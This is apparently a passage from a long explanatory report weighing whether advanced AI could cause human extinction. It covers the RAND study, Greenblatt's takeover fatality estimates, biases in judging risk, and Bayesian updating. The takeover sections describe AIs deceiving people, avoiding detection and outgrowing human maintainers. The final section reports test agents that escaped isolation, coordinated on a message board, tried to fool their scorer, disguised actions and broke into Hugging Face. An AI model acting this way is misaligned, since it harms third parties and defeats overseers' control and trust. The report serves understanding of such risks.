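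Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the authors' hypothesis. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The authors called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

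In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally. Present systems fall well short of that. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they cannot cause humanity to lose control.

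People would probably have some time to respond. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that the AI would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed, then keep acting after society began to collapse. Long preparations give people a chance to notice and intervene, if somebody is watching for them. With geoengineering, that chance would come almost entirely before the gases were released, since they would stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers measures that would help whatever the cause, such as fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst warming gases and better surveillance for pandemics, along with research on AI safety.

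The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods that human researchers had thought of. Its better objection is that an AI could take control first and then take as long as it wanted to kill everyone else. Those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. The group's example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150.

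That changes which obstacles matter, because an AI that already holds power no longer has to deceive people or gain access to their systems. It would still need a motive and a way to keep itself running. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be a very hard way to take power, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do afterwards. A commenter on the reply objected that control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out. That is true of existing weapons, but an AI with centuries to act could build others or search for survivors.

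### Obstacles in the physical world

For the CNN report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, written after Coxon's resignation, Brown (2026) asked people on both sides how software could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, answered that designing a pathogen is only the beginning. He compared making one to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole model collapse. If it were easier than that, he said, designing drugs would be very easy too. An AI would also need a laboratory and supplies. Xing pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are not "all over the place", which he credited to existing laws and supply controls.

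Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that an AI could get people to do the physical work. Researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system trying to cause a pandemic might trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested it could use an automated laboratory instead. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell told AFP that an AI might use robots to make and spread pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, for example by hacking early-warning systems. But he considers human misuse the greater risk over the next year or two.

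These replies address only some of the obstacles. A deceived scientist can provide a laboratory and do the physical work, but the work may still fail for the reasons Xing gives, and each new helper might become suspicious.

Xing's evidence also has a gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traces the reasoning of speakers on both sides, records a sceptic's argument that even capable actors avoid biological weapons, partly because they could not protect themselves. An AI can't catch a disease, so that deterrent would not apply to it. Xing may be too satisfied with present controls. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND has called for more, including restrictions on dangerous information and materials and active detection of misuse.

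For nuclear weapons, the obstacle is access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Brown that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which someone had to introduce with a USB drive. The example shows that the barrier is real but that a person can carry something across it. RAND based its reassurance on the strict safeguards in present command systems, and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* notes that RAND's researchers thought this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions.

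Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* points out that a defender against biological attack must prepare for many methods, while an attacker needs only one that works. For extinction, however, the defender has the advantage, because humanity survives if one large enough community does. Evidence that AI could help someone kill millions is therefore much weaker evidence that it could kill everyone.

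### When nobody can foresee the method

Soares told Brown that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. His case doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Russell makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which probably couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is fine in conversation but not as a basis for legislation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lends him some support, finding that discussion of sudden loss of control has tended to neglect concrete scenarios and risk models.

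In chess, the reply that nobody can foresee a superior opponent's method is perfectly sound. A beginner who faces a grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict the moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99% of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

The forecast is reliable because the ratings are based on many earlier games under the same rules and both players start with equal forces. Without those conditions, it may fail. A grandmaster with only a king cannot give checkmate, and even the most intelligent player cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw.

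The reply is therefore sound when the stronger side has enough resources to win somehow, no fixed limit blocks the result, and good evidence shows that skill decides contests of that kind. The comparison with chimpanzees only partly meets these conditions. Humans can threaten whole species because they have tools, farms and a huge population, which took thousands of years to build up. A single person with none of these could not exterminate a forest full of chimpanzees. The comparison makes it reasonable to expect surprises from a superior intelligence that commands great resources, but it does not show how that intelligence would get them.

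If people use the reply "it would find a way" against every obstacle, including the isolation of remote communities, the need for electricity and the time it takes to build a factory, then no evidence could count against the claim. A believer can avoid this without naming a weapon, by saying what any successful method would require, such as power stations that run without people, and roughly how long that would take to build. Others can then check whether it is being built.

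RAND's study has the opposite weakness, because a fourth method could work even if the three it examined would probably fail. But some of the obstacles the team found apply to any method. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to reach scattered survivors and keep working after the people who maintained it were dead.

The chess comparison is also limited because it implies only that the stronger player will get what it is playing for. An AI that defeated humanity would get what it wants, but that might not include human extinction.

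### Whether AI could do without people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that AI's dependence on people makes human extinction extremely unlikely. They observe that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. The more intelligent species does not always survive. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants.

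AI doesn't compete with people for resources now, because people supply its energy, raw materials and chips. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and everything that connects them were fully automated. Richards and colleagues call each major step towards that a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. They expect the process to be long, because robotics advances more slowly than software. They think that until it is complete, a superintelligence would recognise that it depends on people and try to preserve humanity. A sceptic in *Why They Disagree* goes further, arguing that if an AI that still depended on people did bring down civilisation, it would die out too, and some people would survive.

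This dependence on people is a serious obstacle, and software progress alone does not remove it. But it gives an AI a reason to wait, and it protects people only until the AI can maintain itself. It also would not protect them from an AI that misjudged its own needs, or from one that carried out the orders of a person who didn't care about surviving. And an AI might need only some of the people alive today.

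Soares accepts that people must stop before a certain point, but he doubts that they will recognise it. He told Brown that once robots can build energy infrastructure and the factories that make more robots, they amount to "a new mechanical life form", and that humanity might cross that line silently. So far, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the humanoid robot Optimus, let alone for having such robots build one another. Even so, a checkpoint works only if somebody has the authority to call a halt and is willing to use it. Each automated mine or factory would save its owner money, and no single one would look like the last chance to stop.

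### Why an AI in control would kill people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks how many people would die. He guesses that about half of those alive would die, on average, and that the chance of literal extinction within 300 years is about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but he shows how he reached his numbers, so readers can see which ones matter.

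He gives three reasons why people might die. Killing many of them might help the AIs take power or keep it. The AIs might go on to expand industry so much that it kills people as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Or they might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A high fraction of people die in 25% of cases, including the 15% |
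| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | Many people die in 8% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die overall is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

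The figure for industrial expansion depends on how little time and how few resources the AIs would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. The AIs might have acquired that preference in training, or they might expect another power, such as an alien civilisation they meet later, to reward them for sparing people. He puts the chance that they have at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that it would fail to save people at 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in an industrial race with rival AIs, or never act on such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that a motive exists and saves people. He adjusts this upwards slightly because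 the AIs might care much more about human survival, or might not want a rapid expansion at all.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little about people. One reader who accepted the general argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. At 12%, the chance that slight concern exists and saves people falls from 68% to about 10%. The reader argued that developers would have to do very well at alignment before an AI cared about people in a way people would recognise, and that if developers had done that well, there would have been no takeover. This is a good objection to assuming that AIs would be kind, but it is weaker against Greenblatt's claim, because an AI could have picked up a little concern for people alongside much stronger aims that led it to seize power. No experiment has measured how often that would happen in a system capable of taking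 over.

Soares and Greenblatt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Soares says that AIs that didn't care about people would by default make the world uninhabitable if more computers would serve their goals. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AIs with total power had no motive at all to keep people alive, but he rejects the view that such indifference is overwhelmingly likely. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion of the same question, one participant put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%.

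Industrial expansion also limits RAND's conclusion that extinction would require an AI that aims to cause it. The conclusion may well hold for the three methods the team studied. But an AI that had no use for breathable air or farmland could destroy both while pursuing another goal. It would need enough power that people could not stop it, and it would need to be able to run its industries without them.

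### When a collapse would be irreversible

A collapse that killed most people could still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki judge the severity of an AI disaster partly by whether people preserve their capacity to recover. Vermeer's few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species, but they might not rebuild cities, science or industry. His team excluded societal collapse from its test, so its findings offer little evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

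Survivors might fail to recover because the environment stayed hostile for too long, as it would after a release of long-lived warming gases. They might also lose skills and records faster than they could restore them. A small population is also much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to RAND. If recovery takes ten centuries and survivors face a 1% chance of dying out in each, they have about a 90% chance of lasting long enough (0.99¹⁰). At 10% a century, the chance falls to about 35% (0.9¹⁰). These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the speed of recovery matters as well as the number of survivors.

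The AI itself might be another obstacle to recovery. If it depended on human power stations and chip factories, a collapse would probably shut it down. If it could maintain itself, it might prevent survivors from rebuilding, which would be closer to permanent disempowerment. If no AI remained, the collapse would be irreversible only if it had some other lasting cause, such as a ruined climate. AI could help cause such a collapse, but anyone who claims that it would has to explain why recovery would fail after the AI had gone.

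### Losing control without mass death

In Greenblatt's notes, humans end up disempowered in every takeover, including the 75% of cases in which the species survives. He thinks some survivors might live in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere. Others might keep the Earth, since he estimates that preserving it would probably also take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Either way, they would not decide what happened to them. So RAND's strongest findings, about how hard it is to kill everyone, are not evidence against permanent disempowerment.

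The surrender in 1940 shows that people can lose control with few deaths, but in that case they later regained it. The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside the country defeated Germany. If AIs controlled the whole world, nobody outside would be left to defeat them. They would not grow old as dictators do, and they could replace damaged copies of themselves. But people would keep some bargaining power if the AIs still needed them to run mines and power stations, and they might find allies among rival AIs.

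Extinction could also come much later. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a researcher behind *Gradual Disempowerment* who thinks that, without a change of course, humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, either quickly or gradually. People without power would depend on whoever was in control for their land, food and air. They might live well for generations, but they could do nothing if those in control found another use for these things.

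## Checking how fear and disbelief affect your judgement

Ryan Greenblatt and one of his readers disagreed sharply about whether AIs in control of the world would care even slightly about people. No experiment can yet settle a question like that, so people rely on judgement, which fear, hope, habit and money can all distort. How much they distort it depends on the probability a person starts with and on whether she weighs evidence the same way whichever side it favours.

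### Three people and five observations

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are judging the claim that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Ana starts by giving it a 5% probability, and Ben gives it one in a million. Carla gives it zero because she thinks the idea is science fiction and refuses to consider it. Over the next few years, all three see the same five observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

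If the observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Independent here means that if you already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one observation would not change the probability of the others. Ana's odds go from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of about 63%. Ben ends at about 32 in a million. Carla's odds stay at zero, because multiplying zero by 32 gives zero.

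| | Prior | After five independent observations | After five overlapping observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 63% | 18% |
| Ben | 1 in a million | 32 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla both still dismiss the danger, but Ben could change his mind. Twenty independent observations of this kind would take him just past even odds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. No evidence would change Carla's mind, not even watching a takeover happen, because she refuses to consider the outcome. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone could likewise watch decades of safe progress without becoming more hopeful.

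Few people claim a probability of exactly zero, but anyone who can't name an observation that would raise her estimate is in Carla's position, whatever number she gives. Ben also needs to defend his figure. If he assigned a probability of one in a million to each of a million claims, he should expect only one of them to be true, and few people know enough about the future to be that reliable.

The last column of the table shows the result when the observations overlap. Five newspaper articles about the July break-in at Hugging Face amount to roughly one observation. Five resignations from one company may all follow from the same internal argument. Suppose the first observation has a ratio of 2, but each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.2 once Ana knows about the earlier ones. The combined ratio is then 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1, and Ana ends at 18%. If she treated the observations as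 independent, she would overstate her probability by 45 percentage points. Reassurances can overlap too, for example when five executives all rely on one safety test.

### Why people dismiss a danger

Psychologists have mostly studied these distortions with questions about elections, crime, money and everyday life. Few have tested judgements of AI risk, so applying their results to it is an inference.

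Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, and rated how convincing each was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Each side also reported that its views had moved further from the other's.

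The first result has held up much better than the second. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the design online with 118 people and found gaps of 4.1 and 2.2 points. Their participants also reported that their views had moved apart. But the original experiment had no control group, since every student read the same mixed evidence, and it relied on students to report how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study, likewise found that mixed evidence makes people more extreme, but not often. So people tend to rate evidence they dislike lower, but still learn something from it.

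*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) describes a likely mechanism. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Some extra scrutiny is reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. It becomes a bias when a sceptic examines every assumption in *AI 2027* but accepts an article calling AI a bubble without checking it, or when a believer does the reverse.

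People can also avoid unwelcome information altogether, which economists call the ostrich effect. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian investors looked up the value of their portfolios less often when the market was flat or falling than when it was rising. But Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that another group of investors checked more often after falls as well as after rises. Someone who finds the thought of extinction unbearable may stop reading about AI, and then her estimate won't change, even if she would have weighed new evidence fairly.

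A catastrophe without precedent is also hard to take seriously. In a 2006 draft chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky uses research on floods to explain why. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates reported that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Later work found that dams and levees made floods rarer but also made people careless, so average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky concludes that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. A series of small AI accidents, each followed by a repair, could make people careless, as the dams and levees did.

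But a lack of precedent doesn't always lead people to underestimate a danger. *Imagining the Future*, the 2023 registration of an experiment on beliefs about cyberattacks, sets out a theory that people judge an unfamiliar event partly from memories of similar events. A victim of identity theft, for example, should find a major cyberattack easier to imagine. For AI, one person's nearest memory may be of a helpful chatbot and another's of a film about killer robots, and neither is good evidence about superintelligence.

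Yudkowsky also suspects that people think differently when the subject is extinction. Someone who would never hurt a child may hear about a threat to the whole species and wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He offers this as an observation, without experimental evidence, but it is consistent with how easily people joke about extinction in some discussions of AI.

Professional and financial interests can also encourage people to dismiss the risk. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that many technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them. She added that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions.

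A likelihood ratio helps to decide how far to discount a claim from someone with a stake in it. Suppose an executive would call his company's AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. His assurance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06 in favour of safety, so it should barely change a listener's mind. He may still be right, but the listener needs to see his evidence. A warning from someone who loses money by giving it, as Jacob Coxon probably did when he left Anthropic before his shares vested, should be discounted less, although he could still be mistaken.

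The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a list of biases that could lead developers to underestimate a dangerous system. He wrote it in 2018 and later published it as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Many findings in psychology had failed to replicate by then, so he chose ones with better records. For example:

- Illusion of control: people expect to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. A 1996 review pooled 53 experiments on it.
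- The mere-exposure effect: people come to like things they see often. A review of 208 experiments found the effect reliable, and developers see their own system every day.
- Escalation of commitment: people put more into a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it. Software teams seem particularly prone to this.
- Optimism bias: people tend to think that they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or have a car accident.

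None of these experiments tested engineers working with a powerful AI; Critch himself extended the findings to that case. Large reviews also inherit the faults of the studies they pool, particularly if journals mostly published positive results. And every item on Critch's list leads to too little worry, so a reader who checked herself only against it would miss errors that lead to too much. Critch recognises that overestimating a risk also does harm, because people would lose the benefits of the technology, but he didn't think overestimation was holding AI development back.

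### Why people believe in one

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Carroll attributed the effect of imagining to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind.

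Later studies found that the effect has limits. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine meeting people they knew in familiar places. On the day the students rated the meetings' plausibility from 1 to 5, they imagined some meetings once and others four times. Unpleasant meetings averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times. Pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81, while the ratings for neutral ones barely differed. The more arousing the imagined events became for a student, the more their plausibility tended to rise, although the study could not establish that arousal was the cause.

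In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (2023), Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau found that people who repeatedly imagined an event they were unsure about came to believe more strongly that it would happen. Repetition also helped them picture events they already expected or had ruled out in more detail, but it didn't change their belief in those events. The study only covered events in people's own lives. If the result carries over to AI, vivid stories of a takeover will sway undecided readers most and won't change Carla's mind.

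Something can seem less likely because it is hard to imagine. In an experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), people who tried to imagine a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch it. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith recalls that he could easily picture the burned cities and starvation of a nuclear war, but had no such picture for AI. When he asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the colleague answered "whirling knives". The danger felt unreal to him for years, although he accepted the argument for it. How easily a person can picture a catastrophe depends mostly on what she has seen and read.

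Imagining outcomes can also make people pay less attention to extremes. In *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation* (Kirshner, 2024), people who pictured outcomes of a random process tended to give lower probabilities to the most extreme ones. Someone who imagines how AI might turn out may therefore picture a few moderate futures and neglect both disasters and triumphs.

Adding detail makes a story more convincing, although it can only make the story less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 88 students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The first description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

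In their 1983 paper they used a bet to rule out the possibility that people had misread the question. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students chose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% bet on the longer, apparently because it contained more green and so looked more like what the die would produce.

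Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A different group gave a higher chance to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The effect is more disputed than Yudkowsky's report that it has survived every attempt to explain it away suggests. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer doubted both the logic of such experiments and their relevance to ordinary life, and the error becomes much rarer when people count how many of 100 women fit each description.

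A scenario such as *AI 2027* can therefore feel more likely with each added chapter, and so can a comforting story. Someone might argue that AI will stay safe because developers will test it, regulators will check the tests, rivals will follow the same rules and the off-switch will work. If safety needs all four, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66% (0.9⁴).

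Fear can make people ignore how likely a harm is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In a 2001 experiment he cites, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant said she would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the figures were $1 and $18. The probability hardly affected what people would pay to avoid the shock, though it made a large difference when they stood to lose money. The effect may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the payments were hypothetical and a related experiment from the same paper failed to replicate. In that experiment, people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star, and Many Labs 2, a large replication project, could not reproduce the result in 2018.

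If it does apply to AI, people might feel much the same dread at a 0.1% chance of extinction as at a 10% chance, and demand the same response to both. Véliz told The Irish Times that fear can also paralyse people, or make them hand power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety. This is a good reason to be careful about spreading fear, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

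Finally, people want their work to matter. A researcher who believes she may help to prevent extinction has reason to think her job is extremely important, and her colleagues, friends and income often depend on the danger being real. No experiment has measured how much this affects AI researchers. Carlsmith, who has spent years on the subject, suspects that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, it will be one "connected with our flaws". The discount for executives with an interest in the answer applies here too. If a safety organisation would publish an alarming report whatever it found, the report's alarming tone has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only its contents can count as evidence.

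### Procedures that may correct the error

Telling people to avoid a bias often has no effect. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and was explicitly told not to let hindsight influence them, and 56% still called the city negligent. A useful remedy therefore has to change what people do when they judge a claim.

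Yudkowsky described one such procedure in *Leave a Line of Retreat* (Read the Sequences, 2008). Before weighing a claim that frightens you, you suppose it is true and work out what you would do. His example is someone who may lose her job. She can't fairly estimate the chance of being laid off while she can't bear to think about it. Once she has calculated how long her savings would last, looked at other jobs and planned her next steps, a bad answer no longer seems unbearable, so the estimate becomes easier.

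An engineer at an AI company could suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and ask what she would do. She might move to a different team or employer, or support a law she had opposed. She would probably still go to work, see her friends and save for retirement. Someone who has built a career on AI safety should suppose the danger was never real, and plan what he would do with his skills and how he would explain to himself the years he had spent on it. Both should do this before they return to the evidence.

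Yudkowsky offers no experiment to show that this works. *When Beliefs Yield* gives it some indirect support, with studies suggesting that people resist evidence partly to protect their identity. If so, someone with a plan for giving up a belief without losing her sense of who she is should judge the evidence more fairly. Yudkowsky also claims that picturing a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. Carroll's experiments give a reason to doubt this, because picturing a catastrophe may make it seem more likely. Similarly, *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) found that imagining an option makes people more likely to choose it. It seems safer to picture the world with the catastrophe and the world without it in about the same detail.

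There is better evidence for considering the opposite. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reused the death penalty materials. They told some participants to be as fair and objective as possible, which made little difference. They told others to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, which greatly reduced the bias. People also tend to find an outcome more likely once they have explained it, an effect Hirt and Markman describe as robust. They found that explaining any plausible alternative helped, even if it was not the exact opposite. These experiments used quick tasks with students, so they don't show that the method would keep working through a long public dispute.

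Under this method, a test result can raise your estimate of the danger from AI only if the opposite result would lower it. Suppose Dan starts at 10%, and a laboratory tests whether a new model deceives its supervisors. He thinks deception is 60% likely if the danger is real and 30% likely if it is not. If the model deceives them, the ratio is 2 and his estimate rises to about 18%. If it behaves honestly, the ratio is 40/70 and his estimate must fall to about 6%. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried researcher break this rule by saying he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. A sceptic breaks it by counting every quiet year as reassurance but dismissing every incident as a software bug.

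Carlsmith applies the same logic to changes of mind that people can predict. In 2023 he noticed that each impressive new model frightened people who had expected AI to improve. Their estimates should already have included that improvement.

His own estimate was an example. In a report on how misaligned AI could take over, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant systems by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems were built. He was therefore predicting that, if he one day faced machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

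The general rule limits how much more worried you can expect to become. Your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose you say 1% today but think there is a 60% chance that you will later say 2% or more. Then the average is at least 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, so 1% is too low. More generally, the chance that your estimate will ever grow to x times its present size should be at most 1/x. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. To be consistent, Thorstad would have had to think there was at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise his estimate to 0.2%. He has since called the one in five million figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all, and the rule is no answer to that objection.

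The limit applies equally to people who expect disaster. Someone who is 99.99% sure of it should think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%.

Worry can still grow predictably within these limits. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect a similar small rise as AI improves. A jump to 50% would need new evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is.

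You can't tell from the rule whether future fear would be justified. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more about AI, because he will have seen more of it by then. But the decision to raise an estimate now depends on whether the later fear would come from new information or only from being closer to what you fear. One way to tell is to ask what a new model did that you hadn't expected.

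The rule also doesn't suit very small improvised numbers. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later says one in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has grown ten billion times larger only because she guessed again. People's estimates of AI risk also vary from day to day. Grace suggests this may be because people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. A written list of observations, each with its ratio, makes it easier to see whether a new estimate reflects new evidence or a different mood.

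Carlsmith supports the method with arithmetic and his own experience, not with trials showing that people who use it judge better. He also warns against holding down an estimate that has risen faster than one's old views allowed, just to stay consistent. The old number may have been wrong, in which case he thinks the person should say "oops" and change it.

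## Weighing the evidence so far

A list of observations is only as good as the ratio assigned to each one, and two careful people can choose very different ratios for the same event. Each ratio compares how likely the event is in a world where humanity is on course to fail to manage advanced AI with how likely it is in a world where people make mistakes but keep control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

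In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

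*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. About 1,200 agents had turned a shared tool for installing software into a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

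Most of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out any flag without doing the task. But they wrote that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

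Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one refused and called the activity malicious, in a passage that a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out on LessWrong. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised one action as another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to deceive the scorer, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

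Several security experts blame OpenAI more than its agents. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, who said of some of the accounts the agents reached that "the front door was left open". The security company Bitdefender wrote that OpenAI had failed to isolate its testing system and should be held responsible for the result. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

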